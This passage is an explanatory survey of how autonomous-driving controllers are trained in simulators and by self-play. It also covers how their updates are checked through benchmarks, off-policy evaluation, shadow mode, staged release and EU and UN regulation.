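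A TerraZero scene can include parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Some of the moving cars run the learned controller, each with its own reward weights and vehicle properties. Others use IDM with default, assertive or cautious settings, which may change during a drive, or a planner like PDM. The controller therefore has to learn to drive among cars that aren't all copies of itself.

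The planner trained with this mixture scored 94.2 on val14, a nuPlan benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow and 92.1 for PDM. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers to recorded scenes, it scored 70.9. The best earlier planner in the comparison scored 63.7, and the self-play PPO controller of Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1.

The InterPlan result isn't fully independent of the training, because the benchmark's reactive cars follow IDM and TerraZero trained among IDM drivers. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to practice in scenes that resemble the benchmark's. They also adjusted the planner's reward and vehicle inputs for each benchmark, although they didn't retrain it. Practising likely dangers is a sensible way to prepare a controller, but these scores don't show how it would handle a danger that nobody put into the generator.

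A comparison with recorded traffic avoids the IDM problem. Wu and colleagues tested a version of TerraZero that controls every road user, and scored how closely its traffic resembled Waymo's recordings. For vehicles, it scored 0.740, and SPACeR, which anchors self-play to a network trained on recordings, scored 0.741. TerraZero's vehicles collided in 0.6% of cases and SPACeR's in 3.6%. TerraZero's pedestrians and cyclists resembled the recordings less closely than SPACeR's, scoring 0.688 against 0.729.

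*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at the same time, giving each type its own way of moving and its own reward. Pedestrians, for example, can turn on the spot, and they lose reward for intruding on the road. A vehicle that hits a pedestrian receives double the usual collision penalty.

The clearest evidence for this approach is a comparison with a planner that learned among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. That planner scored 54.2 on InterPlan's 80 standard scenes, while the planner that learned alongside all three types of road user scored 67.5. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 66.7 and 70.1. TerraZero's planner, which also trained with only scripted pedestrians, scored higher on both sets, at 70.9 and 71.3. Learned pedestrians helped in SHRED's setting, but a rich enough mix of scripted road users can apparently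 work as well.

SHRED's traffic scored 0.721 for realism on another version of the Waymo comparison, slightly above SPACeR's 0.717. SMART scored 0.752 after further closed-loop training, so imitation still gives the most realistic traffic. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that right-of-way conventions may never emerge if the reward leaves them out, and suggest that a small amount of human data could help where it is available. They haven't tested the controller on real roads.

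Training without demonstrations still relies on human knowledge, which designers put into the rewards, the maps and the choice of scenes. TerraZero's controllers learned to drive on the left without examples, but the lane directions came from the map, and the simulator penalised driving against them. Obtaining half an hour of recorded driving may be easier than designing a careful reward for every local habit. The generator is more useful for rare dangers, because half an hour of ordinary driving will contain hardly any.

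### What camera images cost

All these self-play controllers receive a list of nearby objects with exact positions and speeds, which makes simulation fast enough for the enormous amounts of practice. The simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues runs up to 390,000 steps a second on one graphics card, so 20 billion steps take about 14 hours. Wu and colleagues report that simulators that draw realistic images run at only tens of frames a second. At 50 images a second, the same training would take nearly 13 years on one machine.

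Designers can add errors to an object list without rendering images. TerraZero has an option, off by default, that adds random errors to positions and drops some objects from the list. Cornelisse and colleagues propose making some simulated drivers "blind" to others, an idea they take from Gigaflow, so that the controller learns to be more cautious. Random omissions only roughly imitate the limits of real sensors, because they may hide a car in plain view for a single step, whereas a parked van can hide a child from one direction for several seconds.

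Simulators such as CARLA use game engines to draw images from three-dimensional models of streets and vehicles. The camera can go anywhere, the other cars can react, and designers can change the weather. But the images lack the visual variety of real streets and many of the faults of real cameras. A controller trained on them may rely on details that no real camera would record.

### Rebuilding recorded streets

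RAD, a 2025 system from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, replaces the artificial town with streets rebuilt from recordings. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small coloured blobs. A program fits the blobs to the recorded camera images and can then draw the street from new positions, so the controller can leave the recorded path, see the result of its mistake and try to recover.

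RAD combines reinforcement learning with imitation of human driving. In rebuilt scenes it had not trained on, it collided about a third as often as planners trained by imitation alone. But the other road users followed their recorded movements, so RAD has the weaknesses of log replay. Exploration also takes the car far from the recorded path, where the simulated images are least reliable because the cameras saw little or nothing.

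In simulation, RAD-2 (2026) adjusts recorded feature maps instead of drawing new images. A feature map is a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings as seen from above, and camera-based planners usually convert their images into one. If the simulated car is 1 m to the left of the recorded car, the program moves the recorded feature map 1 m to the right relative to the car. If the car has turned, the program rotates the map. This takes much less computation than drawing new images and running the image network again.

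Warping can only rearrange what the cameras recorded. If a van hid a pedestrian from them, moving the feature map won't reveal her, although a real camera 1 m to the left might have captured her. Moving the whole map also leaves the other road users where they were in the recording. RAD-2 reports a collision rate 56% lower than its baseline's, as well as a trial of the planner on real roads. The trial is important evidence that the learned behaviour can work outside the simulator. The 56% is a relative figure, though, and doesn't measure how often the car would crash in traffic.

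In PerlAD, road users react to the simulated car, but the camera images do not follow the car's movements, which is the opposite compromise to RAD's.

### Learning from pixels and in generated worlds

Self-play from pixels would combine reactive traffic with realistic sensing, but every learning car needs its own images. With 32 cars in a scene, each step requires 32 views, or more if each car has several cameras. One way to avoid this is to train the controller to drive first and add vision later. Chang and colleagues describe TerraTransfer, which connects a controller trained by self-play to a vision network already trained to interpret images. The combined system drives from camera images without having copied a human expert.

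Both stages need to treat the same road users as visible to the car. During self-play, a controller may slow down for a cyclist who is in its object list but hidden behind a lorry. The camera shows only the lorry, so the vision-based controller may learn to slow down for every lorry or for none. Restricting the object list to visible road users during self-play would reduce this problem and let the controller learn to approach hidden areas carefully.

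Some simulators use a neural network to generate the world, rather than building streets by hand or reconstructing them from recordings. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from the car's laser scanners. Engineers can change how the car drives, the road layout and other road users, or describe a change in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road, which its fleet would hardly ever record.

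Such a model can show a controller situations that no recording contains, which addresses the main weakness of RAD and RAD-2. However, the network also has to generate what happens next, and it can get this wrong. The elephant may look convincing but move in a way no elephant would, or a car may disappear after passing behind a bus. A learner rewarded for avoiding collisions could then learn actions that make obstacles disappear. Waymo's announcement shows what the model can generate, but gives no figure for how much training in these worlds improves driving.

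## How can an update be checked before it drives on a road?

Engineers put an update through further checks before it drives on a road, because a high score in the training simulator doesn't show that it is safe there. Suppose PPO has produced an update that merges into shorter gaps than the controller now in the cars. In the training simulator, the update finishes its routes sooner and has no extra collisions. But the simulated drivers follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), which brakes every time a car cuts in. The update may have learned to rely on that braking, and real drivers don't always brake.

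### Unseen scenarios and a second simulator

The easiest check is to run the updated controller through new scenarios in the same simulator. If it has memorised its training roads, its score will drop. This check would miss the merging fault, because the simulated drivers in the new scenarios also brake every time.

A second simulator with different traffic, physics or images can expose such a fault. Sisask and colleagues discovered how their planner dodged red lights only after they moved it to CARLA. The merge would also end in a collision in log replay, but a real van driver might have braked, so engineers have to examine each failure before they blame the update.

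A controller tested in several simulators has to use the same weights in all of them. Otherwise, the test shows only that engineers can tune it to each one. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which shares its title with Wayve's paper, describes such a test. In November 2026 the research group released a camera-based planner with 68 million weights, along with its code and training data. Training on about 1,800 hours of public recordings took less than a day on eight H100 processors. Earlier planners with fully open recipes either ran on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each. KE:SAI ran one set of weights on six benchmarks and reports that the planner performed about as well as the best comparable ones.

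That planner learned only by imitation, so its results don't show how well simulator training transfers. About seven hours of the training data also came from scenes in AlpaSim, one of the six benchmarks, so not all of the benchmarks were new to the planner.

KE:SAI also describes two shortcuts that work in most recorded driving but can make a planner fail when conditions change. The planner may steer by points marked on its route instead of by the road, which fails when a point lies off the road. It may also keep its current speed instead of reacting to the car ahead, which fails when that car slows down. In the last stage of training, KE:SAI hid each of the three route points with 91% probability, so the planner had no points to follow in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples.

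Controllers that learned in simulators have done well elsewhere too. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that self-play controllers trained entirely on CARLA's maps came close to the best published results on other planning benchmarks. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) trained a planner with PPO in interactive versions of recorded drives, then trained a camera-based planner to copy it. With an extra search over possible actions, the PPO planner averaged 93.57 on three sets of nuPlan scenes and scored higher than the replayed human drives on all three. These scores measure how well a drive satisfies the benchmark's rules, so they don't show that the planner is safer than the humans. Wang reports leading results for the camera-based planner on NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark.

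Passing in two simulators is strong evidence only if their errors differ. If each simulator misses 20% of dangerous faults, independently of the other, only 4% get past both. But simulators that both use IDM traffic will both miss the merging fault, and the share of faults getting past both could stay close to 20%.

Developers can also make a benchmark less reliable by tuning their controllers to it. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a challenge in AlpaSim designed to prevent this. The organisers, who include NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, share development data but withhold the test data.

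### Reweighting recorded drives

Off-policy evaluation estimates an update's return from drives that the current controller has already made on real roads. Drives that the update would have been more likely to produce get more weight:

J(new) ≈ (1 / N) · Σ wᵢ · G(τᵢ), with wᵢ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

This is importance sampling between two controllers instead of between two mixtures of scenarios. In any given situation, the probabilities of what other road users do are the same for both controllers, so they cancel out. The check can therefore use the van drivers' real, recorded reactions without a model of their behaviour.

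In the lane keeper's two drives from earlier, a command of −0.3 had a return of 8 and a command of −0.1 had a return of 4. If an update strengthens the gain from −0.4 to −0.5, the first command becomes 1.45 times as likely and the second 0.54 times as likely. The estimated return is then (1.45 × 8 + 0.54 × 4) / 2 = 6.9, compared with an average of 6 for the current controller.

Each of those drives had only one command. A longer drive's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. At ten steps a second, ten seconds of driving has 100 steps. If the update is 1.1 times as likely as the current controller to choose each recorded action, that drive gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the ratio is 0.9 at each step, the weight is about 0.00003. A single drive can therefore largely determine the estimate.

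Even a small update causes this problem. If the gain changes from −0.40 to −0.44 and the car stays about 0.5 m from the lane centre, the weights vary so much that 1,000 recorded drives of ten seconds are about as informative as 18 drives by the new controller. If the drives last 20 seconds, the 1,000 recorded drives are less informative than one drive by the new controller.

Engineers can cap the weights or look only at the few seconds after each decision. Both reduce the noise, but a cap biases the estimate, and a short window misses consequences that take longer to appear.

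No weighting can make up for actions missing from the recordings, such as merges into gaps shorter than any the current controller has tried. Off-policy evaluation therefore needs some earlier exploration on the road, which training in a simulator was meant to avoid.

### Accepting an update only above a lower bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a rule for accepting updates based on such estimates. They split the recorded drives into two sets and use the first to choose a candidate. They use the second to compute a lower bound that should lie below the candidate's true return with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound is higher than the current controller's return, the program accepts the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the current controller. Using separate sets prevents a candidate from passing merely because it suits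 the drives used to select it.

Suppose the current controller's return is 6.0, the candidate's estimate is 6.9 and the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 12. With a normal approximation, the lower bound from N drives is

6.9 − 1.645 × 12 / √N

With 400 drives, the bound is 5.9, so the program rejects the candidate. With 1,600 drives and the same estimate, the bound is 6.4, so the candidate passes. The approximation is unreliable when a few drives have very large weights. Other bounds hold for any distribution of returns within known limits, but they need far more drives.

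The 95% applies to only one test. If 20 candidates in a row are each slightly worse than the current controller, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The rule also compares expected returns, and a controller can have a higher expected return but crash more often. Engineers could apply the same test to the crash rate, but crashes are so rare that the bound would seldom be tight enough for any candidate to pass.

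### Running the update silently

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new controller runs in a car that the current controller or a person is driving. It receives the live sensor data and computes its own commands, but the car doesn't carry them out. Engineers learn whether the software responds in time, whether it recognises objects in real camera images, and where it would have acted differently. For the merging update, they get a list of the gaps in traffic it would have entered.

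They don't learn whether the drivers behind would have braked. Whenever the two controllers disagree, the car follows the current one, so the new controller never faces the results of its own choice. Gao and colleagues' models also avoided those results when they planned from a human's positions at junctions, and they did much worse when they did the driving. NVIDIA reports a similar problem with Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter driving model. Closed-loop tests in 913 reconstructed scenes revealed collisions and close encounters that open-loop measures had missed.

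The size of a disagreement is also a poor guide to its danger. KE:SAI points out that a change of speed within the lane can take a car further from the recorded path, on average, than a swerve off the road. A car that drives at 9 m/s instead of 10 m/s is 4 m behind after four seconds, and 2 m behind on average. A car that drifts steadily sideways into a ditch 3 m away is only 1.5 m off the path on average. To find the dangerous disagreements, engineers have to work out what each would have led to, which usually requires a simulator.

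### From the test track to the first passengers

The update first controls a real car on a closed track, where the car's tyres, brakes and steering delays can reveal errors in the simulator's physics. Engineers can also repeat the merge with a professional driver in the van, telling the driver not to brake. This would expose the merging fault directly, but only if someone thought to give that instruction.

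*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets a minimum list of tests for approving driverless vehicles. Where relevant to the vehicle's operating area, they include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, a merge into an occupied lane, and a leading vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. These tests can expose serious faults but can't establish a low crash rate. After 50 merges without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, by the rule for zero observed failures.

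Supervised driving on public roads, as in RAD-2's road trial, involves people who don't know they are part of a test. It lets engineers see how ordinary drivers respond when the car moves into a short gap. But a safety driver has little time to react at high speed, and when the safety driver intervenes, engineers can't see what would have happened otherwise. The EU regulation permits road tests only if they pose no risk to other road users, a condition that no drive in traffic can literally meet.

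Staged release limits the harm from faults that get past all these checks. The developer installs the update in a few cars, perhaps only in certain areas, and adds more if nothing alarming happens. Suppose the merging fault causes one crash every 100,000 km and each car drives 200 km a day:

| Cars with the update | Distance in ten days | Expected crashes | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 km | 0.2 | 82% |
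| 100 | 200,000 km | 2 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 6 million km | 60 | practically zero |

Installing the update on a hundred cars first would probably reveal the fault after about two crashes instead of 60, while ten cars would probably be too few. The developer can reduce crashes further by watching for milder warning signs, such as hard braking by the cars behind, and by keeping the previous version ready to reinstall.

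### Why road miles can't settle the question

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety directly. They used a US rate p of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. The rule for zero observed failures then gives the distance needed without a death:

N ≈ 3 / p = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

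A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurs on the way, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Less serious events need much less driving:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without any such event |
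|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The calculation assumes that the controller stays the same throughout. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more miles than any test fleet could plausibly drive for a single update, but the version now in the cars didn't drive all of them. Even a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks to reach 275 million. A developer who waited that long before each update would leave known faults in the cars for over a year.

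Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence about how safe an updated version is. If an update changes only how the car merges, its braking for pedestrians is probably as good as before. But retraining a neural network for merges may also change its other behavior, so engineers have to test old situations again, including past incidents.

Developers offer indirect evidence that an update is safe, such as rates of minor crashes, simulated results and safeguards that remain in place after the update. Minor crashes are frequent enough to count, but they help predict deaths only if the ratio of minor crashes to deaths stays the same. An update that makes a car merge more aggressively on motorways could reduce minor crashes while increasing deaths.

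Waymo evaluates its driving with an AI system called the Critic, which reviews millions of road miles a week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks for dangerous, illegal or uncomfortable driving, such as harsh braking, and engineers review the hardest cases. Automatic review makes this volume of driving manageable, but a fault that the reviewing system doesn't detect can recur in any number of simulated miles without anyone noticing.

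Waymo's cars also carry a separate validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. If an update changes the driving controller but not this layer, earlier evidence about the layer is still partly valid, but the new controller can propose paths that the layer has never checked. The layer is also based on AI, so it needs its own testing. These descriptions come from Waymo, and outsiders can't use them to calculate how many dangerous updates the checks would miss.

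Smaller developers have less evidence from real roads. KE:SAI plans to use a research vehicle to study problems such as sensor noise and calibration, alongside benchmark tests that other researchers can repeat.

### What the rules require of simulations

The European Commission's regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers can use simulations as evidence, but the approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kalra and Paddock showed how hard this comparison is to prove for deaths, so approval inevitably relies heavily on simulated results.

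A manufacturer that uses simulated results has to show that its simulator is credible. The regulation names five properties to assess:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: the training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions

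The manufacturer compares simulated and real measurements, such as positions, speeds and the moment when braking begins. It must identify which settings affect the results most, justify the difference it accepts between simulation and reality, and store every simulator version that produced evidence for approval. It must also be able to repeat random simulations exactly. The assessment then determines which uses of simulated results the authority may accept.

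This procedure can catch a simulator with the wrong tyre friction, but validation is harder when the controller was trained by trial and error. A simulator may match reality closely on every drive of the old controller and still be wrong about the short gaps that the new controller has learned to enter. Validation is much more convincing if engineers choose some of the comparison drives from situations the new controller tends to enter.

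*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the simulation requirements. Until then, driverless vehicles had entered the EU market under a small-series scheme, which capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers, starting with valet parking at no more than 30 km/h, where many of the dangers of exploring at speed don't arise.

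On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would have to argue in a documented safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it in service. They would also need audited safety management, and their virtual testing tools would have to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

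The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave participating governments six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation can take effect as early as the end of January 2027.

A separate proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation combines virtual, track and real-world tests, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules. A proposed amendment from June 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

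### Software changes and learning in use

An authority has to know which software it is checking before it can approve an update, so the EU regulation provides for a number that identifies the software relevant to the approval. The authority's test report also has to confirm that the manufacturer's certificates for cybersecurity and software updates cover the driving system.

A car that changed its own parameters while driving would be hard to fit into this system. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN working document on AI in vehicles, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and have assessed again before installing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. The document describes an approach and is not itself a binding ban. Under that approach, Wayve's Twizy would have needed 11 new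 assessments in its 15 minutes of training, one after each training drive. A commercial fleet can still collect data on the road, but the learning has to take place elsewhere.
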